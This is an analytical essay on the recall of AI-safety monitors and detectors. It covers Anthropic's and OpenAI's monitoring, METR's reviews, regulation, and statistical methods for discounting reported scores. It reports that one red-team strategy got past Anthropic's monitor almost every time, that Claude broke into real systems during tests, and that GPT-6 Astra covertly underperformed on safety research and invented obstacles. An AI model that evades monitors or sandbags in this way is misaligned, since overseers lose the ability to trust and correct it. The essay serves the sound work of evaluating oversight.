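Anthropic publishes its own assessments of whether its Claude models could cause a catastrophe. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), it raised one rating from "very low" to "low". The rating is for the risk that a model will, on its own initiative, use its access to an organisation's systems to cause serious harm, for example by altering the results of safety research.

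Anthropic's argument starts from the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to get around its oversight without leaving evidence. If this is true, Anthropic's finding no sign of severe, widespread misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any. Much of that evidence comes from monitors and audits, so the argument depends on their recall. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

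Anthropic described its monitors in detail earlier in 2026, in a risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Two monitors, both built on Claude Opus 4.6, read transcripts of most employees' work with AI afterward. The first reads only the model's output, including its written reasoning. It covers all the reasoning transcripts from the most common agent programs, but only 5% of those from other tool-using agents. The second also reads the prompts, and it covers smaller samples plus everything the first one flags. An automatic filter then removes common kinds of false alarm, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week.

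Anthropic tested the monitors on models trained to misbehave and on invented transcripts. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, also spent three weeks trying to get past them. Some of the results were:

| Monitor | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | Three models trained to undermine Anthropic | 3 of 3 flagged |
| Output only | Reasoning from a sabotage benchmark, selected for stealth | 96% flagged |
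| Output only | Single steps of invented misaligned reasoning | 72% flagged |
| Output only | Ordinary internal traffic | 1.2% flagged |
| With prompts | METR's medium-effort attack strategies | 7.5 of 10 largely stopped |
| With prompts | METR's best attack strategy | About 0% flagged |
| With prompts | Anthropic's own test set, behind 400,000 harmless tokens | 87% flagged |

Anthropic concludes that the monitors' recall is probably high, but could be very low if a model knew certain strategies. It thinks its models are unlikely to exploit the worst weaknesses, partly because the models didn't name those weaknesses when asked to guess them. But a model that planned to exploit them would have a reason not to name them, so the answers are weak evidence about deceptive models, the kind the monitors most need to catch.

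Anthropic compares the gaps in coverage to a fixed reduction in recall. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the sabotage in the transcripts it reads, but reads only 5% of the traffic. Its recall for a single act of sabotage is then 4.5%. If a model tries 50 times, the chance of catching it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.045)^{50} \approx 90\%$$

This supports the August argument's further claim that a model would probably need several attempts to cause a catastrophe and that Anthropic would notice at least one. But the calculation assumes that the chance of detecting each attempt is independent of the others. A model that used METR's best strategy every time could escape detection on all 50 attempts. Anthropic also acknowledges that, in some cases, most of the harm could come from rare opportunities with large effects.

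### Why the company may know more than its readers

Anthropic still has better grounds for relying on its monitors than an outsider would have for relying on a published benchmark score, mainly because it has access to real traffic. When a model is doing real work, it can't be behaving well merely because it has recognised a test. Anthropic therefore treats monitored use by its own staff as its main protection against models that behave differently in tests. However, a model could also behave well because real work is monitored, and ordinary office tasks may never trigger a rare behaviour.

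Monitors can catch misbehaviour that audits miss. Anthropic has run four exercises in which it trained models to misbehave and then audited them. The audits caught the models in the first three. In the fourth, the model planted bugs in code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, but the monitors flagged it. Anthropic says that it relies relatively more on monitoring and trial use for misbehaviour that appears only in narrow circumstances.

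Researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand and found few important misses. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. Most detector papers lack this kind of check, although it can't rule out rare failures. If researchers read 1,000 random unflagged transcripts and find no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper limit of a 95% interval is roughly $3/n$ when $n$ cases include none). At that rate, ten million unflagged transcripts would include about 30,000 with misbehaviour.

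Anthropic gives some of its newer detectors less weight. Its interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has built tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Monitors based on these tools already run in production, but in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. As long as Anthropic uses them only as supporting evidence, an overstated score for one of them should do limited harm.

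### METR's different reason for the same conclusion

In October, METR reviewed the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

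Anthropic's argument therefore depends on detector evidence, but METR's does not. METR's reason is that the models couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan even without monitors, so a monitor with poor recall wouldn't change its conclusion. That reason will become weaker as models become more capable. A regulator who reads only that METR agreed with Anthropic might assume that the same safeguards would justify the same rating for the next model.

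METR has previously accepted Anthropic's conclusions while questioning the evidence for them. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The main disagreement in METR's review (2026) was about the sensitivity, or recall, of Anthropic's alignment assessment. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about a different risk, automated research, but found the evidence Anthropic presented inadequate.

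Outside reviewers can also see evidence that readers can't. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information, some of it about how they monitor AI use inside the company. But the company being reviewed usually limits what reviewers can see or publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which wasn't about detectors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this, so readers know that they haven't seen most of the key evidence for its conclusion.

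### Traffic that no detector reads

A detector's published recall is irrelevant to traffic it doesn't run on. Several of the worst monitoring failures in 2026 were of this kind.

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers didn't run on traffic from the company's human feedback platforms for eleven months, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Without logs, Anthropic can't simply run the classifiers on the old traffic to see what they would have caught. According to the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is (2026), the August risk report also describes a gap inside the company, where monitoring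 still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, but it missed a fourth incident because an AI agent that helped choose the transcripts overlooked the set containing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, much wider scan. The first stage searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

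The claim that there were no other incidents depends almost entirely on the scan's recall, the share of real incidents it finds. The scan found four out of four, but a scan with a recall of 50% would do so about one time in 16. All four incidents also came from tests built by one outside partner, and Claude had been told each time that it had no internet access, so they are closer to one test of the scan than to four. Adding realistic break-ins of other kinds to the transcripts and counting how many the scan finds would give a better estimate of its recall.

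Anthropic also relied on a classifier when it decided to restart training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused riskier training environments for several weeks and built a classifier during the pause to monitor them. It designed the classifier to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. Most training then resumed, but some environments stayed paused because they needed a manual review or a better version of the classifier. This suggests that the classifier was nearly essential to the decision to restart the rest.

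OpenAI had a similar gap in coverage when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing in July. OpenAI wasn't monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company has since required classifiers that read the activations of its most capable models during reinforcement learning. They sample every token, aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and add about 20% to computing costs. That cost gives companies a strong incentive to leave out models they consider harmless, so their choice of which models to monitor needs as much scrutiny as the classifier's recall.

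### OpenAI's layers and the behaviour they missed

OpenAI now says that companies should document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By the time OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. Monitoring is one of several layers, alongside alignment training, isolated test environments and safeguards that block harmful actions.

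In principle, this makes detector results supporting evidence. Safety layers help most if they fail independently. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of tasks and the monitor misses 10% of misbehaviour. If the misses are unrelated to the kind of misbehaviour, 0.1% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. But if alignment training has removed the obvious misbehaviour and left the subtle kind, the monitor might miss 90% of what remains, and 0.9% of tasks would go wrong unnoticed.

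OpenAI has reported a failure that resembles the second case. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how staff noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when it described it as improving capabilities. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Astra's drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. But Astra didn't openly refuse, and the company's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

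Isolating a model doesn't stop it from doing poor work, and neither does a safeguard that blocks harmful actions, because there is no such action to block. Once alignment training had failed, monitoring was almost the only remaining layer that could have caught this behaviour automatically, even though OpenAI's general design gives monitoring a supporting role.

The case also casts doubt on the drop in flags for serious misbehaviour that OpenAI cited when it released Astra. If the monitors behind that count were equally poor at detecting covert underperformance, the number of flags could fall even as such underperformance became more common. OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of written reasoning, as announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, but that may not help much with a model that puts less incriminating information there.

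OpenAI measured deliberate failure by comparing results on matched tasks, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular transcript shows it. This method needs a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 490 independent graded items in each group. It would also have to guess in advance which comparison to make.

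### What the laws require

The EU, California and New York have passed laws about the most capable models. These laws mainly cover what companies must assess and disclose, and none sets a minimum recall for a monitor.

The EU has the most detailed requirements. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires signatories to test whether their safeguards work as planned and how someone might get around them. These tests must be reproducible and have both internal validity (the result is correct for the test itself) and external validity (the test is a good guide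 to behaviour elsewhere).

Signatories generally have to use independent outside evaluators as well. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. They send their report on each model to the EU's AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 10% of a test's labels are wrong, five samples have a 41% chance of including at least one wrong label. The office can ask for more samples, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

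The code's closest equivalent to a rule about overstated performance is its requirement for "safety margins". When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to leave a margin for errors in its assessments and for safeguards that fail. It may consider how accurate similar assessments were in the past. This is the principle behind a discount, but the companies choose the size of the margin. A separate part of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as some medical and hiring software, to declare their accuracy in the instructions for use. That duty doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it wouldn't cover most monitors inside AI companies.

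California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, judge their safeguards and use third parties to check both. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't require an outside audit. Companies may leave out trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe and justify the omissions and keep the full version for five years.

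SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a company manages them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore break this rule by deliberately hiding its monitor's failures, but probably not by wrongly reporting a recall of 96% because of an unnoticed bug in its code.

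New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, which would have helped anyone checking a detector. But later amendments replaced most of the bill's text with wording modelled on California's law, which has no such requirement. The amended act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

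None of these texts includes guidance for officials on how to treat a score that a company reports about its own detector, or distinguishes scores that a decision depends on from scores that only support it. The EU code requires external validity, which gives officials good grounds to request results on realistic traffic, but the code still leaves it to someone to make that request.

### The Workado case

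One of the clearest official actions over a detector's accuracy came in April 2025, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used ordinary consumer law to accuse the company Workado of misleading customers about a tool for spotting AI-written text. Workado had advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, about as good as tossing a coin if half the texts were written by AI.

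Workado had told customers that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the underlying model was trained only to classify academic text effectively. The plain RoBERTa classifier that Shen and colleagues trained on peer reviews had the same weakness. The 98% figure may therefore have been accurate for some kinds of text, but Workado's customers had no reason to think it applied only to those.

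The FTC finalized its settlement with Workado in August 2025, without a fine. Workado may claim that a detection tool is effective only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report on its compliance.

The FTC's principle that evidence must match the claim as customers understand it would be useful for AI safety, but its method is harder to extend. Testing an AI-text detector takes only a few hundred texts of known origin, whereas there is no similar collection of capable models with hidden goals for testing detectors of those goals. The FTC was also judging an advertisement, which a research paper usually isn't, and it acted only after customers had started using the tool.

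### Checklists and hostile replication

Researchers have proposed standards that a detector result would have to meet before anyone relies on it. They range from a checklist to a requirement that an independent team try to disprove the claim.

REFORMS is a 32-item checklist for science that uses machine learning. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on it, according to *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*. It is designed to prevent errors such as leakage, which invalidated a widely reported claim that a model could predict hit songs with 97% accuracy. It also covers errors of interpretation, such as when researchers don't define what they are measuring or claim that a model is ready for use where nobody has tested it.

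*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that companies publish about new models. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Companies that follow it report how they built and scored each test, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, what baseline they used and how the results led to their conclusions. The standard would need changes before it could be used for detectors, for example adding the measured false positive rate and the source of the harmless cases.

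*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes stricter rules for safety claims, which would stay provisional until they survive hostile scrutiny. For any major claim, researchers would have to commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. They would also have to preregister their hypotheses, report failures, and release their code and data unless they could document why releasing something would be dangerous.

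Some of the problems from earlier sections show how much the three standards differ in what they would probably have caught:

| Problem | REFORMS | STREAM, adapted for detectors | Hostile replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage in the civil-war studies | Yes, if the authors checked carefully | Perhaps | Yes, with access to the code |
| A threshold set differently in the code and the paper | No | No | Yes, if the second team rebuilt the probe |
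| Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The attack strategy that got past Anthropic's monitor | No | No | Yes |
| Failed probes that nobody wrote up | No | No | No |

The checklist and the reporting standard can't reveal a mistake that the authors don't know about, unless filling in the form makes them look for it. None of the three would have caught the last problem on its own, because catching it requires a commitment made before anyone sees the results, as in Registered Reports. Navaie's rules on preregistration and failed results would help only if researchers followed them from the start.

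REFORMS requires little more than the authors' time. STREAM requires a few more pages for each test, and companies may have to withhold details that would help an attacker. Hostile replication takes far more work. METR's attack on Anthropic's monitors took one person three weeks and required access that only Anthropic could give. Fully rebuilding a detector could take longer, and a company might have replaced the monitored model before the work was finished.

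Alignment papers also seem to rarely cite independent tests of their claims. Navaie examined ten and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations. With such a small sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone. In a separate check on eight papers, raters agreed well on how closely each paper followed the proposed rules (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but not that papers that follow them are more reliable.

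If only some researchers adopted the rules, they would publish more slowly than their rivals. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem for institutions to solve, and proposes tiers of requirements so that not every paper would need the most demanding checks.

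## How much to discount a published result

The EU's code of practice requires companies to leave a margin for errors in their own assessments, but lets them choose its size. Anyone who relies on a published detector score faces the same choice. If a paper reports 96% recall and recall in use will probably be lower, a decision-maker needs a lower number to plan with. The discount is the difference between that number and the reported 96%.

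A decision-maker could discount every published score by the same percentage, or by as much as similar detectors' scores fell when someone re-tested them. Stricter options are to give a detector no credit until it has passed a local test, or to assume the worst performance consistent with the evidence. The best choice depends mainly on whether the decision relies on the detector's result or uses it only to support other evidence.

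### A fixed percentage

A rule such as "take 20% off any reported recall" takes no expertise to apply, and a company can't negotiate a smaller discount. It's good enough for a first screening. For example, a team that needs a recall of at least 50% could drop every detector with a reported recall below 62.5%, and would lose little if the rule were sometimes wrong.

Discounting every published result by the same percentage penalizes careful researchers along with careless ones. Suppose two teams build the same probe, with a true recall of 73%. One team sets the threshold correctly and reports 73%. The other makes the threshold mistake described earlier and reports 96%. After a 20% cut, the figures are 58% and 77%, so the careless team still looks better and the careful team's correct figure is now too low.

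A percentage can also give absurd results. Taking 20% off an AUROC of 0.60 gives 0.48, which is worse than guessing. It makes more sense to discount only the above-chance skill, the amount by which a score exceeds the 0.5 that guessing would earn. The share of skill that a detector keeps after a change is then

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{score after} - 0.5}{\text{score before} - 0.5}$$

Published re-tests of lie detectors give very different shares. The first three rows below use the medians that Cooney and colleagues found, the fourth uses results from Hopkins and colleagues, and the last uses the baseline scores that EleutherAI published from *Aletheia's Quest*:

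| Detector | What changed | Balanced-accuracy skill kept | AUROC skill kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | Prompted lies to trained lies | 6% | 61% |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Prompted lies to trained lies | 48% | 68% |
| Unrelated questions | Prompted lies to trained lies | 0% | 28% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | Familiar types of lie to new types | not reported | 44–56% |
| Simple judge | Iris to Notus | 13% | 12% |

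No single percentage discount fits these results. The Goldowsky-Dill probe goes from 61% to 6% when only the metric changes, so a discount measured on one metric can't be applied to the other.

A detector's score also depends on the model it monitors. On the same Iris data, one of the contest's baseline probes had an AUROC of 0.989 on Qwen 3.5 and 0.479 on Nemotron 3 Super. The judge that Cooney and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy of 0.99 on prompted lies by Kimi K2.5 but only 0.53 on those by Llama 3.3 70B, probably because Llama doesn't write out its reasoning for a judge to read. The Goldowsky-Dill probe varied less, scoring 0.89 on Kimi and 0.84 on Llama.

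Averaging the table wouldn't give a good forecast either, because nobody sampled these cases at random. Researchers tend to re-test a detector when they suspect a weakness, and a large drop makes a better paper than no drop. Some detectors show no drop, such as the plain layer-40 probe, which did about equally well on Liars' Bench and on the hidden contest data. The first three rows also share model organisms, so they're closer to one observation than three. Some of the measured drop may come from bad labels. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 recheck the cases in which a model deferred to what it believed were its own earlier views, 46% of the labels proved unstable.

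### A cut based on similar detectors

Governments have a related problem with the cost of public projects, which officials regularly underestimate. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising spending, calls this optimism bias and requires officials to correct for it explicitly at the start of an appraisal. They should base the correction on how far their own organisation's past forecasts missed. If they have no such record, they can use generic percentages from HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*:

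| Type of project | Starting addition to capital cost | Target after good risk management |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 200% | 10% |

The starting figure is the average overrun of past projects at the same stage, so it isn't a worst case. Officials reduce it as they deal with the causes of overruns, but only on clear, independently verified evidence. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a non-standard civil engineering project has an estimated cost of £100 million, which the 66% addition raises to £166 million. Officials then find a risk that would add £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. The addition falls from £66 million to £36 million, and the total becomes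 £146 million, including the £10 million spent on prevention.

A regulator could treat detectors in much the same way. It would start from the average loss in similar re-tests, then reduce the discount if an outside team had rebuilt the detector, checked its threshold or tried it on long prompts. Careful researchers would then get a smaller discount, which avoids the main unfairness of a fixed cut. The preference for an organisation's own record also suits detectors. A company that has launched ten monitors could compare the recall it expected of each with the recall it later measured in staged attacks.

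The percentages themselves don't apply well to detectors. Officials still use them, though they come from a study published in 2002. That may be tolerable for bridges, but it wouldn't be for monitors of models that change every few months. Software, the closest category to detectors, has by far the widest range. Also, a detector's recall is a benefit rather than a cost, and HM Treasury gave no percentages for benefits that fall short because it lacked the data. Instead, it tells officials to calculate a switching value, which is how far the benefits could fall before the project stopped being worthwhile. This is probably the most useful idea in the guidance for detectors, because it doesn't require forecasting how much benefit will be lost.

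Psychology has more re-tests, and they show how uncertain such a discount can be. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 15 topics in which pooled estimates from published studies were on average nearly three times as large as estimates from later multi-laboratory replications. But for one finding, infants' preference for baby talk, the ratio was only about two (0.67 to 0.35). Three standard corrections for publication bias did little to close the gap across the 15 topics, possibly because each must infer the amount of selection from the same small set of published studies.

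Li and colleagues state an assumption about how severe selection is and use it to calculate a range in which each new result should fall. This improved the forecasts, but in one of the two infant projects they tried, too many results still fell outside the 95% ranges. A discount for a detector should also be given as a range with its assumptions stated, and users should expect that range to be too narrow.

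When a safety decision depends on a detector, a regulator might want to use the bad end of the range rather than the middle. HM Treasury describes a cost estimate that only one in ten similar projects exceeds. The equivalent for detectors would be a level of performance that nine in ten similar detectors still reach when re-tested. But estimating that level even roughly would require re-testing at least ten comparable detectors, and the table of lie detectors has five rows.

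### No credit before a local test

A team can ignore published scores until it has run the detector on its own cases, which avoids having to predict how much performance will drop. A local test measures the performance the team cares about on the traffic the detector will monitor, and the detector's inventors can't have tuned the detector to it. This is the best option for a company that can collect a few hundred labelled transcripts in a week.

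True cases are hard to find. A company has millions of harmless transcripts, so it can measure the false positive rate well, but it may have no examples of its model pursuing a hidden goal. It would have to stage some, and staged examples, like published ones, can be mislabeled or too easy. If nobody can build a good test, the detector gets no credit under the rule, however good it is.

Even under a rule that gives published results no credit, a team should still be able to run an untested monitor alongside its existing safeguards and collect local evidence. The rule is much more reasonable when safety depends on the monitor. A safety case that cites only the inventor's own benchmark shouldn't get any credit for the detector's recall.

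### A worst-case bound

The most cautious option is to assume a detector will perform only as well as it would under the worst conditions it might face. This makes sense when an opponent can choose the conditions. A thief who knows that one kind of transaction gets past a fraud monitor will use that kind every time, so the monitor's average recall hardly matters.

Cooney and colleagues outline a way to establish a lower bound on a lie detector's recall. One team trains models to lie, and another tries to catch the lies without too many false alarms. The rules favour the first team enough that the measured recall is lower than it would be in real use. Cooney and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make this argument with high confidence. The team training models to lie probably can't match the computing power used to train a leading model. A model might also recognise the test and lie less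 subtly in it than in real use. They think this problem may be easier than similar ones, because researchers can check whether a lie escaped a detector and can therefore train models to escape it.

The drawback of a worst-case rule is that almost any current detector catches close to nothing in its worst case. METR's best strategy got past one of Anthropic's monitors nearly every time, although the same monitor caught most of the medium-effort attacks. The rule would rate that monitor no higher than a useless one. It can stop a company from relying on a bad monitor, but it can't help anyone choose between monitors or decide how much to spend on one.

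### An inventor's 99% and an outsider's 85%

Suppose the inventor of detector A reports a recall of 99%, and an outsider tests detector B on data its makers have never seen and measures a recall of 85%. Both figures are at a false positive rate of 1%, and both tests have 200 true cases.

Applying the same cut to both figures leaves detector A ahead. If the cut applies only to inventors' own claims, the two detectors tie when it is about 14%, so a 10% cut favours A and a 20% cut favours B. Nobody has a good reason to choose one of these percentages over the other.

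Evidence from similar detectors favours B. To match B, detector A would have to keep about 86% of its skill on hidden data, and most of the lie detectors in the table above kept far less. If A kept 48% of its skill, its recall would also be 48%. But the outsider's data isn't the company's traffic either, so B could still lose skill on that traffic. The hidden test may also have been harder than the inventor's, so A might have scored 85% on it too.

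A worst-case rule doesn't help choose between the detectors if it allows for attackers, because the recall of both might then be close to zero. If it allows only for chance, it favours A, because with 95% confidence A's true recall on its own kind of test is at least 97%, while B's is at least 80%. These bounds account for chance in drawing the 200 cases, but not for tuning or a change in the data, which are the main reasons to doubt A's 99%.

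A company that needs a monitor today to support its other safeguards should therefore probably start with B, then run both detectors on the same set of its own transcripts. For a safety claim that depends on the detector, neither published figure is enough without that test. If the 99% and 85% were results for the same detector, the company should plan with 85% and find out what caused the gap.

### A worked procedure

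These rules work better together, each applied where it is strongest. In the example below, a hypothetical company wants to catch lies its model learned to tell in training, and it starts from the Goldowsky-Dill probe's reported recall of 96%. All recall figures are at a 1% false positive rate.

| Step | Input | Recall to plan with |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | Reported | 96% |
| 1. Recompute at the threshold to be used | Measured by Cooney and colleagues | 73% |
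| 2. Take a lower confidence bound | 200 test cases (assumed) | 68% |
| 3. Correct for selection | Best of 20 variants with highly correlated errors (assumed) | 66% |
| 4. Adjust for shift | 0–48% of skill kept (measured on other models, assumed to carry over) | 1–32% |
| 5. Test on local data | 25 of 100 staged lies caught (assumed) | 25%, and at least 18% |
| 6. Compare with what the decision needs | Cost of misses and false alarms (assumed) | See below |

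The first adjustment is to the threshold, because every later figure depends on it. A team with enough reviewers for only one false alarm per 1,000 transcripts should recompute recall at a 0.1% false positive rate, even if the paper reports it at 1%.

The confidence bound allows for the small number of true cases in most tests. If a detector misses none of $n$ independent cases, the highest miss rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

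$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

A detector that catches all 100 cases in a test could still miss about 3% of cases in general, at 95% confidence. It has to catch 299 out of 299 to show with the same confidence that its recall is at least 99%. A measured recall of 96% implies a true recall of at least 82% if it comes from 25 cases, 91% from 100 and 95% from 1,000. These figures assume the cases are independent, so 100 rewordings of one attack are much weaker evidence than 100 different attacks.

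How to correct for selection depends on the decision. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies companies that test several versions of a product and launch the best performer. If a company only wants to pick the best version, uncorrected scores work well, because inflation does no harm unless it changes which version wins. Correction matters when the company also needs to know how well the winner will perform. A team choosing among probes can therefore use uncorrected scores, but a team quoting a probe's recall in a safety case needs a correction.

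Berman and colleagues found no correction that worked best in every case. When the versions differed a lot, leaving the winner's score uncorrected worked best. When they were nearly equal, it was better to pick the winner on one part of the data and score it on another. Probes on neighbouring layers are nearly equal, so this method should suit them. Outsiders who have only the published score can estimate its inflation from the number of versions and the size of the test.

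The adjustment for shift makes by far the largest difference in the example. Balanced-accuracy skill is half the gap between recall and the false positive rate, so a share $s$ of it converts directly into recall. With an old recall of $r$ and an unchanged false positive rate of $f$,

$$\text{new recall} = f + s\,(r - f)$$

If the detector keeps 48% of its skill, the 66% falls to 32%. If it keeps 6%, the result is 5%, and if it keeps none, the result is 1%, the same as flagging transcripts at random. These discounts may be too large, because part of the loss that Cooney and colleagues measured came from thresholds set on ordinary chat, and the company can set its own. If the company wanted to catch prompted lies much like those in the published test, it could skip the discount and plan with 66%.

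The local test then replaces the forecast. Its result needs no correction for selection if the team fixes the detector and its threshold beforehand and runs the test once. In the example, the detector catches 25 of 100 staged lies, which implies a recall of at least 18% at 95% confidence. If it also flags 10 of 1,000 harmless transcripts, its false positive rate could be as high as 1.7%. The forecast is still useful as a check. If the detector had caught 95 of the 100 lies, the team would need to look for leakage before trusting the result.

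In the last step, the company compares the result with a switching value. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $c$ the cost of reviewing a flag and $L$ the loss that each caught case prevents. If the monitor itself costs almost nothing to run, it's worthwhile when

$$r > \frac{(1-\pi)\,f\,c}{\pi\,(L-c)}$$

Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains a harmful lie, a review costs \$10 and catching a lie saves \$5,000. The switching value, the share of lies the monitor must catch to break even, is then 2% at a false positive rate of 1%, or 3.4% at 1.7%. The cautious estimate of 18% is far above both. In 100,000 transcripts, the monitor would catch 18 of 100 lies and save \$90,000, for about \$10,000 of reviewing at a 1% false positive rate.

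The same detector fails badly when a safety decision depends on it. If the company starts from a 10% chance of a hidden goal, as in the earlier example, the detector needs a recall of at least 91% for the absence of a flag to lower that chance below 1%, and at least 53% to lower it below 5%. With a recall of 18%, the chance falls only to 8.4%. The company would also have to revise any estimate of how often its model lies. If the monitor caught 30 lies, the estimated total would be about 31 with a recall of 96%, but about 167 with a recall of 18%.

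### Combining detectors

A company might hope to make up for weak detectors by using several. If two detectors each miss 10% of true cases and their misses are independent, only 1% of cases get past both. If both miss the same cases, 10% get past, and the second detector adds nothing. In between, the share depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the misses. When each detector misses a share $m$,

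$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

| Correlation between misses | Cases that both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Software engineers have long dealt with this problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training and reference books tend to misread a specification in the same way. A later study found that combining programs could still be useful despite this.

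Programs written by AI also tend to fail on the same problems. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved only 43% or 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model had written them all. Two detectors that each miss 10% of cases would both miss 1% if their failures were independent, but about 6% if they achieved only 43% of that improvement. This is only a rough guide, because voting on a program's output isn't the same as flagging a transcript.

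Prompted judges may be especially likely to fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models' errors are more alike when both models are accurate. A company that upgrades both of its judges could therefore lower each one's miss rate but make their remaining misses overlap more.

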